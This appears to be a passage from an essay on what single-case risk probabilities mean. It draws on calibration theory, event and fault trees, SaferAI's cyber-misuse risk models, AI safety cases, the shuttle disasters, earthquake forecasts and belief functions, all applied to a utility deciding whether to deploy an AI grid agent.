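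Dawid proved that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass every such check, their probabilities must converge as the number of cases grows. This comes close to recovering individual risks from group frequencies, and it doesn't require choosing a reference class. But it holds only in the long run. A forecaster could change the probabilities for any finite set of cases and still pass, so the result doesn't determine the probability for Karl or for the utility. Also, no forecasting method is certain to pass whatever the weather does.

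The probabilities also depend on the information used. A forecaster who adds wind speed and temperature to a record of rainfall should give different forecasts from one who uses the rainfall record alone. On days when the simpler forecast is 40%, the more detailed forecasts should average 40% but vary from day to day. With complete information, they might all be 0% or 100%. Neither forecaster is wrong, and Dawid concludes that a risk is always relative to a body of information.

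Dawid's practical advice is nevertheless personalist. To assess whether a prisoner called Cain will commit a violent act if released, Dawid would consider everything he knew about Cain and about other people, like and unlike Cain, and then decide what odds he would bet at. Others could have limited confidence in his probability if his past forecasts had held up. They shouldn't judge it by its closeness to Cain's objective risk, because Dawid says of objective risks that "there are no such things". He also suggests that a forecaster may do better to use fewer facts, because simpler forecasts are easier to test. Each extra fact leaves fewer past cases to check against, just as narrowing a reference class does.

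### Probabilities as model predictions

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, September 2026) keeps the emphasis on calibration but drops the idea that probabilities are beliefs. On this account, every probability is the output of a prediction method that reduces a situation to a few features and turns them into a number. A weather model does this, and so does a doctor with a mortality table. Even the 1/6 for a fair die comes from a method that considers the die's symmetry and ignores how it is thrown. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette better than the standard odds, which look just as objective as the die's, and they used it in casinos.

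Höltgen calls a set of predictions calibrated if they add up to the number of events that happen. If an insurer gives each of 200 utilities a 1% risk of an outage, the predictions add up to two, so they are calibrated if there are two outages, whichever utilities have them. Calibration also helps people choose a policy. Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day causes one unit of annoyance, and getting wet without one causes three. The umbrella is then worth carrying whenever the chance of rain exceeds 25%. If it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other forecast, no other threshold will lead to less total annoyance.

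On this basis, Höltgen says that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". Different methods are calibrated on different sets of cases, so people can choose one that promises calibration on the sets they care about. That is a reasonable answer for an insurer, or for someone deciding each day whether to carry an umbrella. But the utility's board cares about a single case, where the harm's frequency will be either 0% or 100%, so no prediction in between can match it. Höltgen accepts that calibration is too much to hope for when someone makes only a few high-stakes decisions, and suggests more caution then.

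Höltgen argues that a good record gives some reason to trust even a single prediction. If a method is off by 20 percentage points on average over a large population of cases, fewer than 0.4% of possible samples of 500 would show an error below five points. A good record on 500 cases is therefore unlikely to be a fluke, provided they are a fair sample. But an error of 20 points is twice as large as the highest probability on the utility's panel. Someone also still has to decide which past cases resemble this one, since an expert might have an excellent record on software roll-outs and a poor one on power networks. The reference class problem therefore remains, though it now applies to the expert's track record instead of the deployment, and may be easier to handle there.

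### A patient's 10% risk

Doctors give probabilities for single cases every day, and philosophers of medicine disagree about what these probabilities mean. Devanesan asks what it could mean for a doctor to say that a patient has a 10% chance of a stroke in the next five years. He is replying to Fuller's *Epidemiological Evidence* (2020), which uses the example of a low-risk group in which 3% of people have a heart attack within ten years, or 2% if they take a statin (a cholesterol-lowering drug).

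Fuller thinks doctors usually treat the 3% as a propensity, a tendency in the patient's own body. They say a statin lowers the patient's risk, and the drug works on arteries rather than on the doctor's beliefs. But heart attacks happen when fatty plaque builds up in an artery and ruptures, and nobody has established that this process involves real chance. If it doesn't, each patient's propensity is 0% or 100%, and 3% is true of none of them. Studying a population is like counting the balls in an urn, whereas measuring a propensity would be like examining the faces of one particular die, so even if propensities exist, a population study doesn't measure them.

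Fuller therefore reads the 3% as the credence a doctor should have about a patient when the study is the only evidence. The statin's effect is then the difference between two credences, 3% without the drug and 2% with it, both based on evidence about what the drug causes. However, the trials show only the net effect. The drug might have prevented heart attacks in 1% of patients, or prevented them in 3% and caused them in 2%. This matters for the utility because it is asking about every outage the agent causes. The outage rate could be the same with and without the agent even if the agent caused one outage for every one it prevented.

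Devanesan replies that calling the number a credence leaves open the hard question of which evidence should constrain it. A credence of 3% is reasonable if the doctor knows only the group's rate, but a doctor who also knows that the patient smokes or has diabetes faces the reference class problem again, as Hájek said. Devanesan also considers a patient who takes two drugs. The doctor may know what each drug does alone, but together their effects might add up, cancel out or do harm. Devanesan says that without evidence about the interaction, the doctor cannot rationally adopt any credence.

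A strict personalist would reject that last step, because the doctor must either prescribe the second drug or not, and either choice implies a judgment about the odds. Still, the implied number would depend more on the doctor's temperament than on the drugs. Fuller gives a workable account of what the number means, and Devanesan is right that most of the difficulty is not in defining it. The utility is in a similar position to the patient with two drugs. Its experts may know how the agent behaves in tests and how the network behaves under human operators, but they have little evidence about how the agent and the network behave together. Devanesan proposes modeling the causes of the outcome and deriving the credence from the model.

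### Credences in risk analysis

Engineers who assess nuclear plants had adopted both the credence reading and causal models decades earlier, because they needed probabilities for accidents that had rarely or never happened. In "On the Quantitative Definition of Risk" (1981), Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick define a risk by asking what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. They use "frequency" for the rate at which something happens in repeated trials, real or imagined, and "probability" for a state of knowledge. An analyst can then assign probabilities to possible frequencies.

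Suppose one analyst is sure that the agent causes outages at a rate of 0.6% a year. A colleague thinks there is a 90% chance that the rate is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 5%. Both should give about 0.6% as the probability of an outage at the utility this year. If another utility running the same agent then has an outage, the first analyst's estimate should stay at 0.6%, but the colleague's should rise above 4%.

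George Apostolakis, a nuclear engineer, argued in *Science* in 1990 that the subjective theory of probability was the right framework for safety assessments of rare events, because it lets analysts combine expert opinion with test results and operating records. Under a strict frequency theory, analysts could not include an expert's opinion about a reactor accident that has never occurred in the calculation.

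AI risk analysts have taken up this tradition. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) cite Kaplan and Garrick for separating how often a chain of events begins, how likely it is to continue to the end, and how much harm it does. They cite Apostolakis for using expert judgement where historical data are scarce. They ask each expert for a most likely value and a range around it, rather than a single number, and treat the range as a measure of what the expert doesn't know. The expert who gave the utility the 2% estimate could answer in this form, and would have to say which steps towards an outage the uncertainty comes from.

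## Breaking a unique event into steps

Nobody has seen this agent black out this network, but most of the steps that would have to come first have happened many times. Storms have brought down lines, operators have missed alarms, and repairs have taken more than a day. Risk modellers therefore estimate the probability of each step from whatever records or tests exist for it, then use those estimates to calculate the probability of the blackout.

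Each step then has its own reference class. Although the deployment is unique, there may be sixty winters of data on ice and records of several hundred repairs in the utility's files. The reference class problem remains, because someone still has to choose a class for every step, but the choice is easy for some steps.

Nuclear engineers showed that the failure of a complicated machine could be broken into steps. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026).

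### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches forward, with a branch for each way the next step could turn out. Suppose the utility's outage can happen in only one way, through these four steps (all the probabilities are invented):

1. A storm brings down several lines at once during the year. Weather records suggest 50%.
2. The agent reroutes power onto a line that can't carry it, an error the operators would not have made with their old software. In simulated storms it does this 20% of the time.
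3. The operators fail to reverse the error before it damages equipment and cuts off more than 10,000 customers. In drills they fail 20% of the time.
4. Repairs take more than 24 hours. Past repairs of this kind suggest 50%.

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. The tree has five possible endings:

| Ending | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No storm | 0.5 | 50% |
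| Storm, but no error | 0.5 × 0.8 | 40% |
| Error, which the operators reverse | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 | 8% |
| Damage, repaired within a day | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 | 1% |
| Damage, repaired after more than a day | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 | 1% |

Only the last ending is the harm, so the estimate is 1%. One of the utility's five experts also said 1%, but with the tree, an engineer who disagrees can say which step is wrong.

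A fault tree runs the other way. It starts with the harm and works back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Where several things must all happen, the analyst joins them with an AND gate and multiplies their probabilities. Where any one of them is enough, the analyst uses an OR gate. For example, the operators might fail to reverse the error because no alarm sounds (10%) or because they can't take back manual control in time (11%). If these failures are independent, the probability of at least one is

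0.10 + 0.11 − (0.10 × 0.11) = 0.199,

or about 20%, the figure in step 3. The subtraction avoids counting twice the cases in which both failures occur.

### Steps that share a cause

Multiplying the probabilities along a branch is exact if each one is the probability of that step given the earlier steps. Records and tests seldom provide that probability. The operators' 20% came from drills. Suppose that in those drills an instructor introduced errors at random while every sensor worked. The agent's real errors would not be random. If ice on the sensors produces false readings, the agent and the operators will both see them, so the operators may miss more of the agent's errors than they did in the drills.

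If iced sensors cause half of the agent's errors, and the operators miss 80% of those errors and 20% of the rest, they miss half of all errors, and the probability of the outage rises from 1% to 2.5%. If they missed every error, it would be 5%. Dependence can also lower the probability. If most of the agent's errors were so blatant that the operators missed only 5% of all errors, it would fall to 0.25%. With the earlier figures of a $1 million saving and a $50 million loss, the board should approve the agent if the risk is below 2%, so a single shared cause can reverse its decision.

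Modest errors also compound. If the true probability of every step is 1.5 times the estimate, the true probability of the outage is 5%. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but an analyst who is too optimistic about one step may well be too optimistic about the others.

### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, published a method of this kind in December 2025. It applied the method to cyberattacks by people who use AI, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, report the results. The six steps are:

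1. **Choose scenarios.** Analysts combine types of attacker, target and attack. The examples in the methodology paper by Murray and colleagues allow 560 combinations. SaferAI modelled nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, favouring attacks that were already common and that AI seemed likely to help.
2. **Break each scenario into factors.** These are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The analysts split the probability of success further, using a standard catalogue of 14 things attackers try to do, such as getting into a network and moving around inside it.
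3. **Estimate the baseline.** This is the risk without AI. The data come from police, government agencies, security companies and the press, mostly from before attackers used AI widely. A specialist reviews each model. To test the review, SaferAI falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one specialist, who objected to all three.
4. **Choose indicators of AI capability.** SaferAI used two benchmarks: Cybench, which has 40 problems of the kind set in hacking contests, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities.
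5. **Estimate the uplift.** Experts look at a benchmark task and estimate each factor on the assumption that this is the hardest task the attackers' AI can reliably do. Besides a best guess and a range, they state how confident they are that the truth lies within the range.
6. **Combine the estimates.** A computer fits a probability distribution to each answer and runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which means that it draws a value for every factor at random, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times.

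The result is a spread of possible values for the expected yearly damage. It reflects only the experts' epistemic uncertainty and leaves out random variation in damage from year to year.

For quantities without a natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers, SaferAI uses a PERT distribution. If *a* is its lowest value, *m* its peak and *b* its highest value, its mean is

(*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6.

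A distribution that runs from 10 to 90 attackers and peaks at the best guess of 20 has a mean of 30. The long upper tail pulls the mean well above the best guess, and the expected damage depends on the mean.

Each run of the simulation takes all its values from one expert, because mixing experts' answers would lose the fact that some are more worried than others about the whole attack. Suppose one expert gives every step of a four-step attack a 10% chance and another gives every step 50%. Their chances for the whole attack are 0.01% and 6.25%, which average 3.1%. Averaging the experts at each step first would give 30% per step and only 0.8% for the whole attack.

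These models estimate the worldwide damage from one type of attack in a year, assuming every attacker in the scenario has unrestricted use of an AI with a given level of skill. Someone deciding whether to release a particular AI system would also have to judge how much it adds to what attackers can get elsewhere. The utility's outage is an accident, so its model would need storms in place of attackers, but the rest of the arithmetic would be the same.

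### What the cyber models found

SaferAI approached 43 security specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, in two rounds with a discussion in between (a version of the Delphi method). With ten factors and five levels of AI skill, even this one scenario required about 50 sets of estimates from each expert.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. As Murray and colleagues acknowledge, this may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. The 100% limit does little to narrow disagreement among the utility's experts, whose probabilities all lie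 between 0.2% and 10% and can still differ by a factor of fifty.

Some experts whose best guesses were far from the group's average were no less sure of themselves than the rest, judging by the width of their ranges. Murray and colleagues calculated a rank correlation between the width of each expert's ranges and the distance of the expert's best guesses from the average. It varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. One expert also estimated a factor at a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

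For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used simulated experts: five copies of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, each given a description of a different security specialist to imitate. On the ransomware scenario, which also had human experts, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the estimates are multiplied together, and the increases in total risk implied by the human estimates could be more than ten times as large as those from the simulated experts. The close match on probabilities is therefore weak support for the simulated totals. Nobody knows the true values, so the match also doesn't show that either group's probabilities are accurate.

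With the best AI of October 2025, expected damage rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. In some scenarios AI mainly increased the number of attackers, and in others it mainly made attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging.

The two exceptions were ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by top-level state hackers. The simulated experts' explanation was that AI tools would hinder or mislead such skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which can lower the mean even when the best guess goes up. For example, the baseline of 10 to 90 attackers has a peak at 20 and a mean of 30. If a simulated expert raises the peak to 22 but gives a range of only 15 to 30, the mean falls to about 22. In the model, AI then reduces the number of attackers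 by about a quarter, although the simulated expert's best guess was a slight increase.

Murray and colleagues sensibly advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and suggest using them to compare options, such as which defence to improve first. In the utility's tree, halving the chance that the operators miss an error halves the risk along that path, whether that risk is 1% or 5%. The board could buy better alarms on that basis without trusting the total, but it would need to trust the total to decide whether to approve the agent.

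### Confidence in a safety case

A developer can also start from the opposite claim, that the system is safe. A safety case is a structured argument for such a claim, in which evidence supports intermediate claims and these support the top claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) shows how to work up from the evidence to a probability for the top claim.

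Barrett and colleagues apply this method to part of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, which claims that the developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline within seven days. For this to be true, monitoring must detect the attack within one day, staff must revise the safety case within five more, and the developer must switch the system off within one more. For illustration, they give these three claims probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% on the evidence. They add four more probabilities for the reasoning that links the evidence to the three claims and the claims to the conclusion. Multiplying all seven gives a confidence of about 20%.

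Another method adds up the doubts. The doubts about the three claims are 40%, 10% and 20%, which total 70%, and the other four bring the total above 100%, so the guaranteed minimum confidence is zero. Although Barrett and colleagues list independence among the assumptions of this method, the minimum holds however the doubts are related. Multiplication does need independence, and they question whether independence holds here, since the same team and budget might be responsible for all three tasks.

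To have 95% confidence in this one part of the case, the developer needs about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components. If the utility's vendor wanted 99% confidence that the agent would not cause the outage, and its case also had seven components, it would need about 99.9% confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such high confidence in claims about future events.

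An event tree is meant to estimate the probability of the harm itself, while a safety case gives the degree of belief in a claim that would make the harm unlikely. So 20% confidence in the seven-day claim doesn't mean an 80% chance of harm, because even if the developer would respond too slowly to an attack, there might not be one.

Adding detail also makes an outage look less likely in an event tree but makes safety look less certain in a safety case, because every added step must occur and every added claim must hold. Barrett and colleagues note that a more thorough safety case can therefore score lower. Their framework lets assessors adjust the score by hand, but the result then depends partly on the assessor. With an event tree, the temptation is instead to add steps, because the lower total can seem to reflect careful work.

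### The space shuttle

Few one-off risk estimates are ever tested, but NASA's space shuttle flew often enough to test estimates of its risk. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he found that estimates of the chance of losing the vehicle and its crew on a flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and management gave the lowest.

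NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*, a rate of about 1 loss in 68 missions. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the probability of two or more losses would have been about 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been less than one in a million.

People disagreed in the same way about a single component, the main engines, so breaking a machine into parts evidently doesn't make people agree about the parts. Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, estimated the chance of a main engine failure at 1 in 10,000, and NASA's own engineers at its Marshall centre estimated 1 in 300. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable, while NASA management again said 1 in 100,000.

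Feynman describes no step-by-step calculation behind the low figure, and NASA officials defended it by contrasting "numerical probability usage" with "engineering judgment", so it would be wrong to blame event trees for it. Some of the better estimates came from counting past failures. A range safety officer counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Leaving out the early flights of new designs, Feynman thought 1 in 50 more reasonable for a mature rocket, and perhaps a little under 1 in 100 with special care. The shuttle had two such boosters, which doubles the risk.

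Feynman's estimate for the Space Shuttle's main engines shows how to use a record of part failures without assuming it is complete. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of operation, and 13 of those failures came in the first half. Engineers had probably fixed many of the causes, but Feynman thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so he put the chance of such a failure at 1 in 500 per engine per mission. This didn't include the risk from known faults that hadn't yet been fixed.

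The *Challenger* accident also shows how people can misread a near miss. Hot gas had eroded rubber seals in the boosters on earlier flights. The erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a seal would fail, so officials spoke of a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, so the erosion was evidence that nobody understood what was happening. The utility could make the same mistake. If its operators reverse six of the agent's errors in the first month, a manager might conclude that the operators are a reliable safeguard and overlook the more important fact that the agent makes far more errors than the tree assumed.

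*Columbia* broke up because insulating foam from the external fuel tank had struck its wing during launch. Feynman had studied the boosters, the engines and the avionics, but nobody had studied the tank or the orbiter in the same way. A risk model built from the parts Feynman examined would have had no branch for the *Columbia* accident.

### Missing paths

Jackson and colleagues raise this problem for AI, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts. A model covers only the scenarios its makers thought of and had time to include, so the workshop's participants regarded many current estimates as lower bounds. Engineers can add a "leak" term, a probability for all the paths they have not modelled, much like Feynman's allowance for surprises. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity but acknowledge that they have not included every path.

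The utility's tree leaves out a path that the definition of the harm explicitly includes. The agent might send out repair crews in a bad order, making an ordinary storm outage last thirty hours instead of twenty. If this path has a probability of 1.5% and doesn't overlap with the first, the total rises from 1% to 2.5%. Paths that start with a malicious message to the agent or a faulty vendor update would raise it further.

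Jackson and colleagues reply that a lower bound still helps people find the main paths to harm and compare safeguards. They concede that it is much less suited to showing that a system is safe enough, for which a regulator would want an upper bound. The estimate is also a lower bound only if the modellers have not overestimated the paths they included. A leak term would help, but the modellers would have to estimate its size. The obvious basis is how often similar systems have failed in ways nobody expected, which requires a reference class for the agent as a whole.

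The utility can also ask experts about the whole event. Murray and colleagues accept that experts answering a broad question can draw on knowledge of paths that no one has written down, but they worry that a very broad question makes each expert weigh many things at once. With very narrow questions, experts may imagine different mechanisms for different steps, and the combined answer may then describe no coherent scenario. The utility can ask both kinds of question. If an expert's probabilities for the steps multiply to 1% but the same expert gives 10% for the outage as a whole, the difference might come from a missing path, a dependence between steps or a mistake, and the utility can ask the expert which.

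### Dependence and validation in practice

SaferAI's models account for some of the dependence between steps. The experts estimate the chance of each step assuming the earlier ones succeeded, and they base their estimates on what the attackers' AI can do. This partly accounts for related skills, since an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. The models don't link the chance of success to the number of attackers, although easier attacks should attract more people. They also treat defences as fixed, although real defenders would respond to a wave of successful attacks.

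Adding the missing links takes a lot of work because the number of pairs that might be related grows quickly, from ten with five factors to 45 with ten. Jackson and colleagues warn that each link needs new estimates, which may be too uncertain to improve the model. That is a reasonable argument for leaving links out of a model with dozens of factors. The utility's tree has only four steps and six pairs, so its analysts have less reason to assume independence, particularly where one ice storm affects the sensors, the agent, the operators and the repair crews.

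Validation is harder to fix because the AI catastrophes that these models describe have not happened, and people build the models to prevent them. Analysts therefore cannot check the models against records of past events, as they can with a model of flood risk. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a model instead. A controlled trial can measure how much an AI system helps novices with one stage of an attack, and analysts can compare the result with the experts' estimate for that stage. SaferAI has proposed registering predictions before such trials. One of its models also predicts that a type of ransomware attack will increase once AI masters BountyBench, and the increase should be large enough for security companies to notice.

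Before the handover, the utility can run the agent through simulated ice storms and drill the operators on the errors the agent actually makes, with the same false sensor readings on their screens. This would test the second and third steps together and replace the weakest assumption in the tree with a measurement. These tests would not reveal a path that the simulator's designers had also overlooked.

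Analysts can also vary the inputs to see which ones matter. When the estimate is a simple product of the steps' probabilities, the same proportional error in any step changes the result equally, so the least certain step needs the most testing. In the utility's case, that is probably how the operators would respond to a real error by the agent, since the weather and repair times have long records.

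Because no single structure is clearly right, Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models on different assumptions and comparing them. For example, the utility's risk might be 1% in one model and 4% in another, but better alarms might reduce it more than a limit on the agent's switching rate in both. The board could then choose alarms over the limit with some confidence. The two estimates would still lead to different decisions about whether to approve the agent, and averaging them to 2.5% would resolve that only if the board had a reason to give them equal weight.

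## The case against a single number

If the utility averages two risk models' estimates of 1% and 4%, its board sees 2.5%, which looks the same as a 2.5% that an insurer calculated from thousands of claims. Sceptics argue that when little is known, a single probability hides the lack of evidence, and people who see only the number will trust it too much. Seismologists have argued about this for decades because they also give probabilities for periods that nobody can rerun.

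### An earthquake forecast for San Francisco

In *Major Quake Likely to Strike Between 2000 and 2030* (1999), the US Geological Survey (USGS) put the probability of an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or greater in the San Francisco Bay region before 2030 at 0.7 ± 0.1. In *What is the Chance of an Earthquake?* (2009), the statisticians David Freedman and Philip Stark tried to work out what this estimate meant and concluded that the standard interpretations of probability do not apply to it.

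The 0.7 is hard to interpret as a frequency, because that would require many repetitions of the same thirty years. If it is a credence, someone has to hold it, but it came from a mixture of geological maps, rules of thumb, expert opinion, physical and statistical models, and computer simulations. The "± 0.1" is even harder to interpret, because on a strict credence view there is no true probability that the 0.7 could differ from.

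Freedman and Stark answer that "Probability is a property of a model", a line that Stein and Friedrich (2014) quote in an article on earthquake hazard maps. That alone is not much of an objection, since Höltgen holds the same view of a fair die's 1/6. But people have tested models of dice and coins against a great many throws. Nobody can test a model of large Bay Area earthquakes within a human lifetime, so the model behind the 70% may or may not describe the ground under San Francisco, and Freedman and Stark see little reason to believe its probabilities.

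USGS later changed the figure to 62% for 2003 to 2032, and then to 72% for the period up to 2043 in *Earthquake outlook for the San Francisco Bay region 2014–2043* (2016). In 2026 the figure rose to 74% for the next thirty years. According to ABC7 News' *Odds of major earthquake striking Bay Area in next 30 years increasing*, the latest rise came because stress had built up on the faults during the extra years without a major earthquake.

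That reasoning is correct in a model where stress accumulates steadily until a fault slips, so a quiet decade raises the forecast. In a model where large earthquakes happen at a constant rate, a quiet decade leaves the forecast unchanged, or lowers it slightly if analysts re-estimate the rate. Stein and Friedrich say that seismologists don't know which assumption to make and often use both inconsistently.

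Nearly 27 of the first forecast's thirty years have passed without the earthquake, but that is hardly evidence against the forecast. If the 70% was spread evenly over the period, the chance of going this long without it was about one in three.

Japan's national hazard map failed more clearly. Its makers divided the ocean trench off the Tohoku coast into segments about 150 km long and used historical records to infer how large an earthquake to expect on each. They put the probability of strong shaking there within thirty years below 0.1%. Within two years, in March 2011, five segments broke together in a magnitude 9.1 earthquake. The 0.1% depended on an assumption about earthquake size, and nobody could tell from the number how weak that assumption was.

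Mapmakers usually redraw their maps after such surprises. Stein and Friedrich point out that a lottery commission doesn't change its odds when somebody wins, so the mapmakers evidently don't regard these earthquakes as just bad luck. Redrawing the map is reasonable, because an event is evidence against a model that gave it a very low probability. But it also suggests the mapmakers were never as sure of the model as a bare 0.1% implied.

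### What seismologists can test

Mulargia, Stark and Geller (2017), in *Why is Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) still used?*, extend the criticism to expert panels. In some hazard studies, typically seven to twelve experts seek consensus on the probability of each branch in a tree of scenarios. Mulargia and colleagues doubt that combining the opinions of experts who don't know the answer produces knowledge. They note that nobody needs expert opinion to apply Newton's law of gravitation, because a school student and a Nobel laureate will calculate the same force. That standard is too strict, since weather forecasters also disagree and still have good records. But panels on large earthquakes have no comparable record. Mulargia and colleagues accept that such a tree may be useful for an engineered system with a few well-understood parts. That description fits the utility's switches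 and transformers better than it fits the agent.

Other seismologists defend the forecasts. In *Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws in or misunderstandings of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis?* (2012), Hanks, Beroza and Toda reply that critics have confused records of earthquakes with calculations of how strongly the ground will shake. In *Testing for ontological errors in probabilistic forecasting models of natural systems* (2014), Marzocchi and Jordan argue that people can test a probabilistic model once they specify, from outside the model, which past and future observations to treat as exchangeable.

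The defenders' best evidence comes from California. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* (Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) compared next-day forecasts from 21 models with 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more. Computers had issued the forecasts automatically between 2007 and 2018, before anyone knew the outcomes. Twenty of the models were consistent with the total number of earthquakes, and 15 with their locations.

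The agreement on numbers depended on the test. Only two models passed a simpler test that did not account for how earthquakes cluster. All the forecasts were also too low on the days when four major bursts of activity began, which are the days people most want to know about.

These were one-day forecasts, mostly of modest earthquakes, so they don't directly support a thirty-year forecast of a large one. Any indirect support depends on whether large earthquakes are just bigger versions of small ones, and *Handling Uncertainty in Models of Seismic and Postseismic Hazards* reports that seismologists are split on this. Even a correct hazard map can look wrong in one area, because a real area has only one history to compare with the map. In *Insights into earthquake hazard map performance from shaking history simulations*, simulated histories that followed a map's own assumptions sometimes produced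 far more strong shaking than the map predicted.

The utility has the same problem, because a good record of forecasting the agent's daily switching errors would only weakly support a forecast of day-long blackouts.

### Belief and plausibility

One remedy is to report the state of the evidence along with the probability. Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, explains how in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026). Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three faces. One has a star and two are blank. Before the die is rolled, that person could give three different numbers for a star:

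- **Belief** is the strength of the evidence for a star. One face of the six certainly has one, so belief is 1/6.
- **Plausibility** is what remains after subtracting the evidence against a star. Two faces are certainly blank, so plausibility is 4/6.
- **Probability** is a best estimate of how often a star will come up. One of the three visible faces has a star, so a reasonable estimate is 1/3.

The gap between belief and plausibility is 3/6, the share of faces the person hasn't seen. Once they have seen all six, the three numbers are the same.

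Getting 1/3 requires assuming that the hidden faces are like the visible ones. Someone who gave each hidden face an even chance of having a star would say 5/12, and someone who thought such dice had only one star would say 1/6. Belief and plausibility need no such assumption, which is their main attraction.

Belief functions come from a theory that the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Unlike the probabilities of a claim and its opposite, the degrees of belief in them don't have to add up to 1. In Lohn's example, a witness called Mrs. Peacock is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Her testimony justifies a belief of 0.8 in his guilt, but the other 0.2 isn't evidence of his innocence, because an unreliable witness can still accuse the right man.

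Lohn describes an expert's position with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty of harm (*C*), certainty of no harm (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). Belief in the harm is *C*, plausibility is *C* + *I*, and Lohn calculates the probability as *C*/(*C* + *N*). Two of the utility's experts might then look like this:

| Stated probability | *C* | *N* | *I* | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.001 | 0.499 | 0.500 | 50.1% |
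| 10% | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.990 | 99.1% |

The two experts agree completely about the evidence that the agent will cause an outage, so the fiftyfold difference between their probabilities comes from how they judge the evidence that it won't. The first expert may have seen tests that the second hasn't, or may trust the same tests more, and the board could find out which. Lohn makes the same point about two groups whose estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI differed by a factor of 250. Those groups' stated reasons suggest that they disagreed about the evidence for the danger as well as the evidence against it, but nobody had asked them the questions needed to separate the two disagreements.

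### Combining two experts

The method becomes less reassuring when someone has to combine several experts' estimates. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe, and asks what to do with the remaining 85% and 80%.

Suppose the remainders, 0.85 and 0.80, represent what the experts don't know. Neither expert then has any evidence against a catastrophe, so their reasons for expecting one accumulate. The combined belief in a catastrophe is 1 − (0.85 × 0.80), or 0.32, and its plausibility is 1.

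Now suppose each expert assigns all the remaining belief to no catastrophe. Multiplying the experts' numbers gives 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 for agreement on a catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 for agreement on none. The other 0.29 is conflict, where one expert's evidence points to a catastrophe and the other's points against it. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so belief in a catastrophe becomes 0.03/0.71, or about 0.042. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

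| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |

The same two opening numbers can therefore give a belief anywhere from 0.03 to 0.32. Most of that difference comes from how the remainder is interpreted, which Lohn would settle by asking the experts. Choosing between the rules is harder, because it depends on whether two contradictory expert judgments cancel out or show that neither expert knows enough.

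Both rules multiply, so they assume that the experts' evidence is independent. Each of the utility's five experts gave a probability of an outage, which leaves a remainder. If we treat the remainders as ignorance, the combined belief in the outage is about 13%, higher than any expert's estimate. If we instead treat them as belief that there will be no outage, Dempster's rule gives about one in four billion, although the lowest estimate was 0.2%.

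The rule gives such a tiny number because it treats each expert's estimate as separate evidence that the agent is safe. Most of what the experts know is probably the same fact, that day-long blackouts are rare, and the rule counts it five times. If all five had started from a shared rate of 1% and then each added independent evidence, Bayes' theorem would give about 2.2%. For experts who have judged the same evidence differently, Lohn instead recommends a version of logarithmic pooling, which keeps the result between their individual estimates.

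Lohn also shows that the two rules nearly agree if an analyst treats each expert as only 30% reliable. Belief is then about 0.08 and plausibility about 0.58 under either rule. But the 30% figure is no easier to justify than the experts' probabilities.

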